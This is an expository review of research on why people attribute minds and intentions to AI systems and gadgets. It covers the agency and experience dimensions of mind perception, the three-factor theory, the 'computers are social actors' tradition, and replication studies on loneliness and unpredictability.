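# Which situational cues lead people to attribute minds and intentions to AI systems

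## What it means to attribute a mind to an AI system

Mind attribution means judging that something has mental states, such as beliefs, intentions or feelings, or acting as if it did. People do this with one another, and also with pets, gods and machines. They have done it with conversational programs from the beginning. ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, used fairly simple pattern matching, yet its users credited it with understanding and empathy. Researchers still speak of an "ELIZA effect", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses to mean finding more understanding or empathy in a program than its workings warrant.

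In the best-known recent case, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced in 2022 that LaMDA, a language model the company was developing, was sentient and deserved to be treated as an employee. In a conversation he published, he told the model he assumed it would want more of his colleagues to know it was sentient, and asked whether he was right. The question already ascribes a wish to LaMDA. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* that questions like this may have confirmed what Lemoine already believed. They compare his case to a virtual-reality experiment in which Andersen and colleagues sent people through an empty forest to look for other beings. Those who expected a 95% chance of meeting someone "saw" more beings than those who expected a 5% chance, and the expectation mattered more than whether mist hid the trees.

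Psychologists who study such cases mostly ask what made the person see a mind in the system, not whether it has one. In Lemoine's case, the possible causes are hard to separate. The model wrote fluent and responsive English, Lemoine asked it leading questions, and he seems to have started with an expectation. A cue is a feature of the system, its presentation or the situation that may change how much mind a person attributes to the system.

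### Agency and experience

Someone who thinks a chatbot is scheming and someone who thinks it is sad both attribute a mind to it, but they attribute different mental capacities. The standard way to draw this distinction comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to the study's website compared 13 characters, two at a time, including a five-year-old girl, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with gaze, facial expressions and babble. Each survey concerned a single capacity or judgement, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys, which together covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements.

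They then scored each character on each capacity and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of capacities that rise and fall together. The analysis found two factors, whereas one would have been enough if people saw mind as a single quantity, of which a frog has a little and an adult a lot. The first factor, experience, is the perceived capacity to feel, sense and be conscious, and it included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and six other capacities. The second, agency, is the perceived capacity to think, plan and intend, and it included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Some later studies call this second dimension "intelligence". God scored high on agency and low on experience.

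The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). The pain they expected to feel at harming a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). So a user who blames a chatbot for bad advice may be responding to a different impression than a user who feels uneasy about deleting one.

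The split between experience and agency is less clean than the labels suggest. Experience alone accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%. Hunger belongs almost entirely to experience and self-control almost entirely to agency, but in the paper's supplement Gray and colleagues report that consciousness goes with both about equally (loadings of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency), and thought is similar. So when surveys ask whether a chatbot is conscious, as they often do, a yes doesn't show which kind of mind the person has in view. The analysis also rests on differences between 13 characters, only one of them a machine, so it describes how people distinguish very different beings, such as a frog and a god. Researchers have to check each time whether people's opinions of one particular chatbot divide along the same line.

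The survey also does not explain why one person sees more mind than another in the same thing. Gray and colleagues compared respondents by age, sex, religion, politics, dog ownership and other traits. Republicans, for example, saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. But only 23 of the 234 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 12.

### The three-factor theory

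*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the most influential account of when people see more or less mind in something. It covers anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. Mind attribution is the core of anthropomorphism but not all of it, since people can also attribute a gender or a humanlike body to a machine. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo name three determinants, one about what people know and two about what they want.

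"Elicited agent knowledge" is what a person knows about humans, brought to mind by something that resembles one. People know a lot about humans and have firsthand experience only of being one, so they use this knowledge to understand an unfamiliar thing that acts, provided that the knowledge comes to mind easily and seems to fit. Nicholas Epley, in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, describes this process as automatic and says that eyes or a voice on an object can be enough to trigger it. People should therefore attribute minds more readily to a system that looks, sounds or converses like a human, and less readily when they have other knowledge to apply. For example, an engineer who can explain a chatbot's reply by its training has less reason to attribute it to a bad mood.

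The relevant knowledge is an understanding of how AI systems work, which is different from domain expertise or frequent use. A radiologist may be excellent at reading X-rays without knowing how the software that marks them up works, and a person can talk to a chatbot every day for a year without learning what produces its answers. Lemoine was an engineer, so his case fits the prediction poorly, but one person's case cannot refute a claim about tendencies, especially when the theory includes two other factors.

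Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Adam Waytz's *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces the term to the psychologist Robert White in 1959. Attributing a mind to something can help explain its behavior. If a program keeps deleting a paragraph, a user who decides "it doesn't like my introduction" has at least an explanation and an idea of what to try next. The theory predicts that people will attribute more mind to a system when they badly want control or when the system behaves unpredictably.

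Sociality motivation is the wish for social contact. The prediction is that people who lack connection to other humans will more readily see a companion in something that isn't one. Loneliness might have this effect partly because people who want company look harder for social signals. Experimenters have since directly tested the predictions about loneliness and control.

The theory treats anthropomorphism as a matter of degree, whereas Gray and colleagues found two dimensions of mind. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) draws on both to ask whether the wish for contact and the wish for control lead people to focus on different dimensions. This is plausible because a lonely person has reason to want a companion that feels, while a person struggling with a machine has reason to work out what it is planning. If the two wishes do have these different effects, a study that uses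 a single anthropomorphism score could miss an effect on only one dimension.

### Social rules without belief

A rival tradition started from the observation that people behave socially towards computers even though they would never claim that the computers have minds. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford called this "computers are social actors". In one of their experiments, two computers differed only in voice. Participants thought the one with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and the one with a male voice knew more about technical subjects. In other experiments, people were polite to computers or treated them as teammates.

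In a 2000 review of this work, Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism could not explain it. According to Lombard and Xu's *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (2021), Nass and Moon reasoned that anthropomorphism involves a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", which their participants did not hold. They proposed mindlessness instead, meaning that people have practised social rules so much that a few social signals trigger them before people consider whether they apply. Byron Reeves and Nass added an evolutionary explanation, arguing that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved in a richly social way was alive and usually human, so the brain had no need for a separate way of responding to machines that behave like this.

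The disagreement with the three-factor theory is partly about the word "anthropomorphism". In the 1992 talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass described the same kind of result as showing that "computer-sophisticated individuals exhibit anthropomorphism". Eight years later, anthropomorphism was rejected as the explanation because the word had come to mean a considered belief. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo do not define it so narrowly, and the automatic triggering by eyes and voices that Epley describes sounds a lot like mindlessness. The remaining dispute is whether a person's needs and knowledge change the response, as the three-factor theory predicts, or whether everyone responds in much the same way. Reeves and Nass firmly held the second view, reporting that every group they had tested responded socially, whatever its age or knowledge.

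The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a third way of understanding talk about machine minds. He uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program does better by thinking "it wants my queen" than by trying to trace the electricity through the chip. A person can use this method without settling what the thing is like inside. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people will say a clock or a car has "its own agenda" while fully understanding that a real mind might need a brain.

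### Telling the three accounts apart

Suppose a user types "thank you, that was kind" to a chatbot. The user may think the system meant well, may be following a habit learned from dealing with people, or may find that the chatbot works better when treated as a cooperative partner. The sentence fits all three explanations, so a researcher has to run an experiment to distinguish them.

One way to test these accounts is to change the person's state while keeping the chatbot the same. If making people feel lonely leads them to attribute more mind to the chatbot, that supports the three-factor theory. The effect would be hard to explain as an automatic habit, and loneliness should not matter if people attribute minds purely to predict behavior. Changing people's wish for control is less informative because, under the intentional stance, we would also expect more talk of beliefs and desires when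 prediction matters more.

Researchers could also give people a better way of predicting the system, such as a short rule for when it will refuse a request. People who used mental language only to predict the system would no longer need it, while those who used it out of habitual politeness should continue. Under the three-factor theory, people who wanted control would lose interest in the chatbot's mind, while people who wanted company would stay interested.

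Attributing experience to an AI system also differs from attributing agency to it. Attributing beliefs and goals to a system helps people predict what it will do next, but saying that it is quietly suffering often doesn't help them predict anything. People who say this and mean it are therefore attributing more to the system than Dennett's intentional stance requires.

People with AI knowledge are the obvious group to compare. The three-factor theory predicts that they will attribute less mind to AI systems, but Nass and Moon saw no evidence that computer experts were immune to social responses. Both could be true if experts respond socially to computers while denying that they have minds.

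Another possible explanation is that people who are polite to a computer are really being polite to whoever programmed it. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* by giving all participants the same interaction but telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people think of the programmer even when told they are dealing with a computer, both groups should respond the same way.

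Lombard and Xu collect some of the evidence that is hard to reconcile with any simple version of these accounts. Some people laughed when a robot greeted them, which is not a mindless response. Users also showed different personalities to chatbots than to other humans. However, adding cartoon characters to a computer interface made the computer more attractive and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective, as it should have if anthropomorphism explained the response. Lombard and Xu conclude that anthropomorphism can be mindless or mindful. They expect the mindless kind where a technology has many strong cues, such as a face and a human voice, and the mindful kind where it has few, as when drivers name their cars. This seems sensible, although a theory that includes both kinds is harder to disprove.

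### The politeness experiment, thirty years on

The social-actors view claims that time and familiarity should not weaken the effect. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) tested this claim by repeating the politeness experiment that Nass and colleagues published in 1994. That experiment is based on the idea that people judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them directly than when that person is out of the room.

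In one experiment, participants used a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. The computer told everyone that they had answered eight questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on 21 items such as "friendly", "competent" and "fair". Half entered their ratings on the same computer, and the rest used an identical one in the next room. To avoid humanlike cues, the designers gave the program no face or voice and never had it call itself "I".

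In a 1994 study with ten people in each group, people who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who rated it on a different machine gave it 4.5. Heyselaar tested 132 people in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average score of 5.7.

Heyselaar interprets the effect as a response to new technology that wears off as people get used to it. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily were not used to one that behaved socially, and now everyone is. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, an undated preprint, fits this interpretation. Adults aged 18 to 29 showed no effect, but older adults still did, especially those between 43 and 51, roughly the generation of the Stanford undergraduates in the original experiment.

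The result has other possible explanations. With only ten people per group, the 1994 difference may have been partly or wholly due to chance, in which case no effect has worn off. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people today assume all computers are connected, so answering on a different computer no longer feels more private. The scores give this some support. If politeness had disappeared, the same-computer score should have fallen towards 4.5, the franker score from the different computer in 1994. Instead, it stayed about the same and the different-computer score rose to match it, as would happen if people were now polite on both computers. This is only a hint, because comparing raw scores across two countries and three decades is risky.

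Either way, the replication weakens the claim that everyone responds socially to any computer at any time. It is much less relevant to present-day chatbots. Heyselaar suggests that they too will stop seeming like social actors as people become familiar with them, but the experiment used a machine that lacked nearly every cue a chatbot has, most importantly conversation.

### How researchers measure mind attribution

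Most studies give participants a list of capacities and ask them to rate how far the system has each one. These rating scales let researchers separate agency from experience, but they record what people are prepared to endorse when asked. A person who talks to a chatbot like a friend every evening may still circle "not at all" next to "has feelings", because that is the sensible answer. The form of the question also matters. Gray and colleagues asked respondents which of two characters had more of a given capacity, so their data rank the robot relative to a frog and a fetus without establishing that anyone thought it had a mind.

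Researchers can measure mind attribution less obtrusively by counting how often people write that a system "thinks", "wants" or "knows". This works on real conversations, without anyone having to fill in a form. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) draws on measures of this type to study simulated conversations between users and assistants. But ordinary language is full of dead metaphors. As Lombard and Xu note, clocks have faces and hands, and computers die. "It thinks I'm in Paris" may just be the shortest way to say that the location setting is wrong, but somebody taking Dennett's stance would say the same thing.

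Behavioural measures, such as the politeness experiment, do not require people to say whether something has a mind. Reinecke and colleagues describe another example, with infants of 12 to 13 months, who cannot fill in a scale. The infants watched an adult converse with a furry box that beeped in reply, and when the box then rotated, they followed its "gaze" as they would a person's. Behaviour can reveal responses that people would deny or do not notice in themselves. But it shows only that they acted as if there were a mind, and on Nass and Moon's account people do that without attributing one. Brain imaging is also inconclusive. Epley points to findings that thinking about certain objects activates the regions people use to infer what others are thinking, and he takes this to suggest that talk of objects having minds is more than metaphor. He may be right, but people could also use those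 regions to work out what a fictional character wants, so the activation does not show that they believe the object has a mind.

Different measures can give different results for the same people. Lombard and Xu cite work by Fussell and colleagues in which people anthropomorphised robots to different degrees in their spontaneous responses and their considered opinions. When two studies of AI systems reach opposite conclusions, it helps to check first whether one used ratings and the other counted how often people thanked the system.

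### Trust, deference and over-reliance

Much of the worry about mind attribution is that people will believe what a humanlike system tells them, which is different from attributing a mind to it. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, whether stated in a questionnaire or revealed in a choice. Deference is forming or changing one's own judgement to match the system's advice. Over-reliance is following the system's output when it is wrong.

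A person can easily show one of stated trust, deference and over-reliance without the others. A student might say in a survey that chatbots make things up, then that same night paste a chatbot's reference list into an essay without checking it. This student reports low trust but defers to the chatbot completely. The deference is over-reliance only if some of the references do not exist, even though the student behaves the same way in either case. Reinecke and colleagues also mention cases in which students would have got better results by trusting the chatbot more.

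Reinecke and colleagues also review findings that link anthropomorphism to trust. People who describe Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in human terms, such as "fun-loving", tend to trust it more. In a study by Cohn and colleagues, participants used a simulated language model, and those who believed it was more humanlike also found it more trustworthy. These correlations do not establish that seeing a mind makes people trust. The influence could run the other way, with people who have relied on an assistant for a year without trouble growing fond of it and starting to describe it like a person. Good answers could also make a system seem both cleverer and more dependable. And some people probably rate any technology highly on any question, which would produce the same correlation.

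Questions about agency and trust also overlap. Agency includes memory, planning and thought, and people consider much the same things when deciding whether a system is competent enough to depend on. A correlation between agency and trust may therefore come partly from measuring one impression twice. Experience overlaps less with trust, because the ability to feel pain does not obviously make a system better at giving tax advice. Trust measures can also be imprecise. One item in the Alexa research is about whether people know how to get Alexa to do tasks without knowing how it works, which sounds more like confidence in one's own skill. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which people felt less responsible for a task when their partner was a humanlike robot, and they interpret this as greater trust in the robot. It could equally mean that people find it easier to share blame with a humanlike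 partner.

Experiments that change a cue give better causal evidence than correlations, but they don't by themselves show that mind attribution caused the effect. People trust self-driving cars more when the cars have a voice, a name and a gender. If researchers randomly assign people to cars with or without these features, they can conclude that the features raise trust. They can't conclude that this happens because people see a mind in the car, since a voice also makes it easier to follow what the car is doing, which alone may raise trust. To show that mind attribution was the cause, researchers would have to change how much mind people see while keeping the system's accuracy and the clarity of its explanations fixed, then measure whether people follow its advice more often, including when the advice is bad. This is difficult because most ways of making a system seem to have a mind also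 change what it tells users or how well they understand it.

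## Experiments on loneliness

Researchers have tested the three-factor theory's prediction about loneliness by comparing lonely people with others and by making some participants feel lonely. The best-known experiments used alarm clocks, pets, gods and pictures of robots. A 21-day trial with a companion chatbot was closer to how people use AI systems today, but most of the evidence that loneliness matters comes from the older work.

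Researchers have used "loneliness" for several states that can occur separately. Chronic loneliness is a lasting gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. Momentary exclusion is a feeling of being cut off, which an experimenter can produce in minutes with a film clip or bad news. The wish to connect is the theory's sociality motivation. Lonely people do not always have this wish. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* notes that they also tend to watch for social threats, distrust others and withdraw from them. A man whose friends have all let him down, for example, may be very lonely but want no company. The wish can also occur without loneliness, as in a student who goes out every night and wants still more company.

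### Gadgets, gods and pets

The main source for the loneliness claim is *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008), which reports three studies. In the first, people reported how lonely they generally felt and rated gadgets on humanlike traits such as free will. One gadget was an alarm clock that rolls away so that the sleeper has to get up to switch it off. Lonelier people rated the gadgets as more humanlike.

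The original study had only 20 participants and measured loneliness with three questions, according to John Protzko's review of the plan for a later replication, which appears in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (Chambers, 2022). In a sample of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.2, the study would have had about a one-in-eight chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate would have been more than twice the true value.

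In the other two studies, the researchers tried to produce loneliness, which is a better way to test whether it has any effect. Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural* describes the procedures. In one, participants from the University of Chicago filled in a personality questionnaire and then received what they thought was a computer's forecast of their lives. Half read that they would be lonely later in life, and half that they would always have close ties. Those given the lonely forecast reported stronger belief in ghosts, angels, the devil, miracles, curses and God. Participants had also rated their beliefs beforehand, and those who already believed in God believed more strongly after reading that they would be lonely.

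In the other experiment, undergraduates watched a film clip and tried to empathise with the main character. Some saw Tom Hanks alone on an island in *Cast Away*, some saw a clip from *The Silence of the Lambs* meant to frighten them, and a control group saw the sports comedy *Major League*. Everyone then picked three traits from a list to describe a pet they knew well, and rated their belief in the supernatural. The *Cast Away* group was the most likely to pick traits such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic", and reported the strongest supernatural beliefs. Because the frightened group did not respond this way, Epley and colleagues argue that bad moods in general do not explain the result. But the *Cast Away* clip probably made people sad as well as lonely, and sadness may not have the same effects as fear.

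Neither outcome is quite mind attribution. Someone who comes to believe in angels has changed their opinion about what exists, whereas a chatbot user already knows the chatbot exists and has to judge what it is like. On the pet list, "sympathetic" counted as a humanlike trait and "fearful" as a simple description of behaviour, although both words refer to feelings. A lonely person who calls the dog sympathetic may see more mind in it than other people do, or may see the same amount and mention the part that comforts them.

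In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies and found effects half the size of the originals. One of the replications repeated a comparison from the 2008 paper with 78 participants and did not find good evidence that making people feel disconnected strengthens their belief in supernatural beings. A sample of 78 can easily miss a modest effect, so this result lowers confidence in the original without refuting it.

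### Are chronically lonely people different?

The gadget correlation was replicated at first. In an online study of 178 people reported in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci, 2016), lonelier participants again rated gadgets as more human. Attachment anxiety, a trait that combines an intense desire for closeness with fear of abandonment and constant alertness to social signals, predicted the ratings better than loneliness did.

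Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) then ran a much larger test, reported in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*. They recruited Americans through the online work platform MTurk and kept 885 after exclusions. Participants rated the original gadgets as well as pets and supernatural beings, and filled in a longer loneliness scale that included the three original questions. The study was a Registered Report, which means reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. This prevents researchers from adjusting their hypotheses to fit the results, and it commits reviewers to judging the plan regardless of the findings.

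Xiao and colleagues found "weak-to-no empirical support" for a link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. Christopher Chambers, the editor who handled the report, calls it a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024). The study had 885 participants, enough for even a correlation of 0.07 to be statistically significant. It had about a 95% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.12, at which loneliness would account for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. So if lonely people do rate these gadgets as more human, the difference is far smaller than a study of 20 people could reliably detect.

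However, Xiao and colleagues tested only correlations, whereas the 2008 paper's findings on pets and gods came from experiments. The lack of a correlation with people's usual loneliness does not show that a sudden feeling of isolation has no effect.

Another problem was that the ratings bunched at the bottom of the scale. Protzko, who reviewed the finished study, called the low scores his biggest concern and asked how they compared with the original ones. Xiao and colleagues explain in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* that they could not tell, because the 2008 paper gives no average for the gadgets.

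If the ratings in the original study were just as low, its correlation means very little. Suppose that 17 of 20 people give every gadget the lowest possible score and the other three give slightly higher ones. The correlation then depends on how lonely those three are. It is around 0.6 if they are the loneliest in the sample and near zero if they are about as lonely as everyone else. Nobody can now check whether this happened in 2008, but a sample of 20 is too small to prevent it.

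Low ratings also weaken the replication's negative result. When nearly everyone says an alarm clock has no free will at all, the ratings can't show whether lonely people are slightly more tempted to think it has some.

There is some evidence that the gadget ratings in the replication could still detect real differences, because participants who thought the gadgets were easier to control rated them as less human. The ratings therefore had at least a chance of detecting an equally large link with loneliness. A link with controllability was slightly easier to detect, though, because participants rated the same gadgets for controllability and humanness but answered the loneliness questions about themselves.

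Xiao and colleagues also found that their measures of anthropomorphism barely correlated with one another. This matters because the 2008 paper treats humanising gadgets, gods and pets as three forms of one tendency, so that a result about pets supports a result about alarm clocks. If people who humanise one kind of thing are hardly more likely to humanise another, each of the three results has to be judged on its own evidence. The pet result comes from one experiment and the gadget correlation from a sample of 20, and neither is much evidence about chatbots. Xiao and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a measure before using it, which nobody had properly done for these measures.

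A defender of the original finding could reply that the gadgets were out of date. A clock that runs away from its owner was a novelty in 2008, and people may have got used to such things, just as Heyselaar suggests they got used to computers that behave socially. Xiao and colleagues anticipated this objection and point out that if they had used newer gadgets and found nothing, critics could have said the study was no longer a replication. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether the gadgets had lost their effect. Bartz and colleagues still found the correlation with a runaway alarm clock in 2016, so the clock would have had to lose its effect quickly after that.

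The simplest explanation for the studies' differing results is that the correlation is real but very small. If it were 0.1, a study of 178 people would find a significant result about one time in four, so a positive finding from Bartz and colleagues would not be very surprising. There may also be no correlation, in which case their finding was due to chance.

Even a solid correlation would not show that loneliness makes people see minds in objects. People who get some companionship from objects could instead become lonelier because they put less effort into human relationships. Bartz and colleagues raise this concern, suggesting that anthropomorphism could let disconnected people put off making friends, which is riskier. Another trait, such as attachment anxiety, could also make people both lonely and inclined to humanise things.

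*Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, a pilot study, measured behaviour instead of using rating scales. People aged 75 and over who lived alone had a voice assistant at home for eight weeks. Their loneliness at the start was the main predictor of whether they greeted the device with friendly phrases. The researchers take this to mean that lonelier people treat the assistant as more human. They may be right, but the social-actors view offers another explanation. People who are used to saying good morning may say it to anything that answers, and the loneliest participants probably had the fewest people to greet.

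### Making people feel excluded

Researchers can make people feel cut off for a few minutes, but they cannot randomly assign them to years of loneliness. The results for robots are mixed. In one experiment, people who had been made to feel lonely humanised the social robot FloBi more than a control group did. *Robocalypse?*, a paper on attitudes towards robots, takes it as established that situational loneliness increases mind attribution to robots. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) calls the evidence inconsistent, citing one study in which loneliness increased the tendency to humanise robots and another in which loneliness decreased it.

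Its explanation for the conflict is that lonely people often perceive social cues as threats, so the robot's appearance may matter. A robot with a very human face might attract a lonely person or put them on guard, as a stranger would. If that is correct, loneliness has no single effect on mind attribution, and experimenters would have to vary the robot's appearance as well as the person's mood.

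Experiments with faces provide better evidence that disconnection changes how people respond to social cues. *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy* (Powers and colleagues, 2014) reports two studies that used a series of images blending human faces with dolls' faces. In both, people who felt socially disconnected needed fewer clearly human features to judge a face alive. The method also avoids the bunching that spoiled the gadget ratings, because everyone has to start seeing a living face somewhere between the doll and the human.

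It is unclear whether the disconnected participants saw more life in the faces or saw the same thing and became more willing to call it alive. Judging whether a picture shows a living being is also different from judging whether a chatbot, which the user knows to be a program, has feelings. But the result fits the theory's suggestion that people who want company search harder for signs of it.

*Social Connectedness Promotes Robot Anthropomorphism* (Dang and Liu, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that social exclusion leads people to attribute minds to robots. In the first of three studies, Dang and Liu divided 299 Chinese adults into three groups. One group recalled times when they had felt connected to others, another recalled times when they had felt disconnected, and the third was a control group. Everyone then watched a short video of a man knocking over a robot and rated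 the robot's ability to think, feel pain and have free will.

The compensation account predicts the highest ratings from the disconnected group. Instead, the connected group gave the highest ratings, and the disconnected group's were about the same as the control group's. Dang and Liu had checked that the recall task changed how connected people felt, but the task may have been too mild. Remembering a lonely weekend is less upsetting than hearing that one will be lonely in later life, and a stronger experience of exclusion might have had an effect.

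### Feeling connected can lower or raise anthropomorphism

Another way to test the theory is to satisfy the wish for company and see whether anthropomorphism falls. Bartz and colleagues did this in the same study of 178 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*, some participants thought of someone important to them whom they trusted. They listed six of that person's traits, imagined being together, and wrote a few sentences about their thoughts and feelings. The others did the same exercise about an acquaintance. Everyone then read descriptions of four gadgets and rated the gadgets.

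The people who had thought about someone close rated the gadgets as less human. Because this was an experiment, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the exercise changed the ratings. According to the theory, remembering a close relationship reduces the wish for contact. But the exercise also makes people think in detail about a particular person, and an alarm clock may seem less human after a vivid memory of a sister than after a vague memory of a neighbour. To rule this out, researchers could have people describe someone they know very well but don't like.

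Bartz and colleagues had people remember feeling close to others and found less anthropomorphism afterwards, but Dang and Liu found more after giving their connected group a similar task.

The results may differ because the studies used different objects. An alarm clock offers little companionship, so a person who already feels loved has little reason to attribute a mind to it. A robot is at least a possible companion, and feeling secure with other people may make someone more curious about a new one. The comparison groups also differed. Thinking about a mere acquaintance could leave people feeling a bit short of closeness, which would raise the ratings in Bartz's comparison group. Dang and Liu's participants, after recalling warm relationships, may also have felt sorry for a robot that a man had just knocked over. Sympathy could increase the pain ratings in particular without anyone wanting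 the robot's company. Dang and Liu showed that the effect remained when they controlled for positive mood, but this does not rule out sympathy.

No experiment has yet used both recall tasks with both kinds of object, which would show whether the kind of object makes the difference. Until one does, neither result can safely be used to predict how a contented person will respond to a chatbot.

### Does this contradict the three-factor theory?

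Dang and Liu propose an alternative to the idea that people anthropomorphise to make up for missing relationships. In their "growth-oriented" view, people also humanise things to explore the social world. People who feel accepted, they argue, find social contact rewarding and become interested in more of it, including with robots.

Their second study tested whether interest in robots explains the link between feeling connected and anthropomorphism. They had half of 200 participants recall feeling connected, asked everyone how interested they were in interacting with robots, and then showed them pictures and descriptions of a receptionist robot called Xiaody and a companion robot called Lovot. The results fitted a statistical model in which feeling connected increased interest in robots, and interest increased anthropomorphism. The first link is experimental, but the second is a correlation,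 so people may instead be more interested in robots because they see more of a mind in them.

The third study, with about 100 people, addressed this by changing interest directly. Some participants agreed with statements expressing interest in interacting with robots, while others disagreed with such statements. The researchers then falsely told them that their interest was high or low. The high-interest group attributed more human properties to both robots.

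Dang and Liu's third study supports the theory's claim that the wish for social contact increases anthropomorphism. Their first study contradicts the prediction that a lack of company also increases it, because the people who felt most connected saw the most humanness in the robot.

If the theory reconciles the findings by saying that lonely people humanise robots because they need company and connected people do so because they enjoy it, it can explain any result after the fact. To make it testable again, researchers would have to measure how much each person wants contact before showing them the robot, then check whether that measure predicts the ratings in both groups.

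The wish to connect therefore has better experimental support as a cause than either kind of loneliness. Experiments on momentary exclusion have produced conflicting results, and the evidence on chronic loneliness is only correlational, with very weak correlations in the largest sample. The evidence for the wish to connect is still thin. People who have just been told they are keen on robots might give generous ratings to seem consistent, and being interested in robots is narrower than wanting company. As Hedrih (2023) points out in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, none of Dang and Liu's participants interacted with a real robot. Their measure also combined thinking, pain and free will, so it can't show whether people who want contact attribute more experience in particular, as *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* would suggest.

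If the wish for company matters more than loneliness itself, that could also help explain why the replication found so little effect among its 885 participants. Someone desperate for company and someone who has given up on it get the same score on a loneliness questionnaire. If the first humanises machines more than average and the second less, the two effects cancel out. In Jennifer Bartz's sample, attachment anxiety, which includes an intense desire for closeness, predicted the ratings better than loneliness did, and attachment avoidance did not predict them. Bartz interprets this as a sign that people humanise things because they are actively looking for support. The idea would be fairly easy to test by asking chatbot users how much company they want as well as how much they lack.

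## Experiments on unpredictability and the need for control

The three-factor theory's other motive is effectance motivation, the wish for understanding and control. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported six studies of this motive, which still make up most of the experimental evidence for it. Five examined what leads people to anthropomorphise machines, and the sixth tested whether seeing a mind in something makes people feel they understand it better.

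### From a surprise to an intention

Suppose a scheduling assistant moves a meeting that nobody asked it to move. The user wants to know whether it will happen again. They don't know how the software works, but they know a lot about people, who move meetings because they want something. If the user decides that the assistant "wanted to free up the afternoon", the change makes sense, and they can guess that it will move Thursday's lunch next. The guess may be wrong, but the user feels less lost.

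Adam Waytz's chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* considers why attributing an intention to something feels like explaining it. Attributing an intention lets people draw on what they know about themselves, and it may also turn separate events into a pattern. Waytz's example is a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed 30 people a film of moving shapes. All but one described the film as a human drama. Heider later wrote that without motives the film was "a chaos of juxtaposed items".

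Other evidence suggests that people look harder for patterns when they lack control. In experiments by Whitson and Galinsky (2008), some participants received random feedback on a task or wrote about a time when they had no control. They then saw more objects in pictures of fuzzy dots, and more patterns in the stock market, than other participants did. But people can see a pattern in the stock market without attributing it to a mind, so these results support only part of the account.

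The rest of the account makes three predictions that researchers can test separately. People should see more mind in a machine when it behaves unpredictably. They should also see more mind when they have a stronger reason to predict its behavior, even if the machine does the same thing. Once they see a mind, they should feel that they understand the machine better.

### Unpredictable computers, clocks and robots

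Waytz and colleagues first asked students about their own computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer seemed to "have a mind of its own" (a correlation of 0.52). Another 63 students judged whether their computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, and these judgments had a correlation of 0.34 with malfunctions.

"A mind of its own" is a poor test phrase because English speakers say it about any machine that doesn't do what they want. This could explain why the correlation was higher with that wording, but the samples were so small that the difference could also be due to chance. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that malfunctions are unpleasant as well as unexpected, and that people who know little about computers may both have more trouble with them and be more likely to see a mind in them.

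To deal with these problems, the researchers varied how they described each gadget while keeping the gadget the same. They had 32 people read about 30 robotic devices, half described as predictable and half as unpredictable, and swapped the halves for some participants. One device was Clocky, the runaway alarm clock from the loneliness studies. In the predictable version, owners could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, Clocky simply did one or the other. Participants rated whether each device had intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally.

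The unpredictable gadgets scored an average of 2.02 on a seven-point scale, against 1.69 for the predictable ones. Participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't just giving them higher ratings on everything. But both averages are close to the bottom of the scale: most people still thought the gadgets had little or no mind, and unpredictability made them slightly less sure of that.

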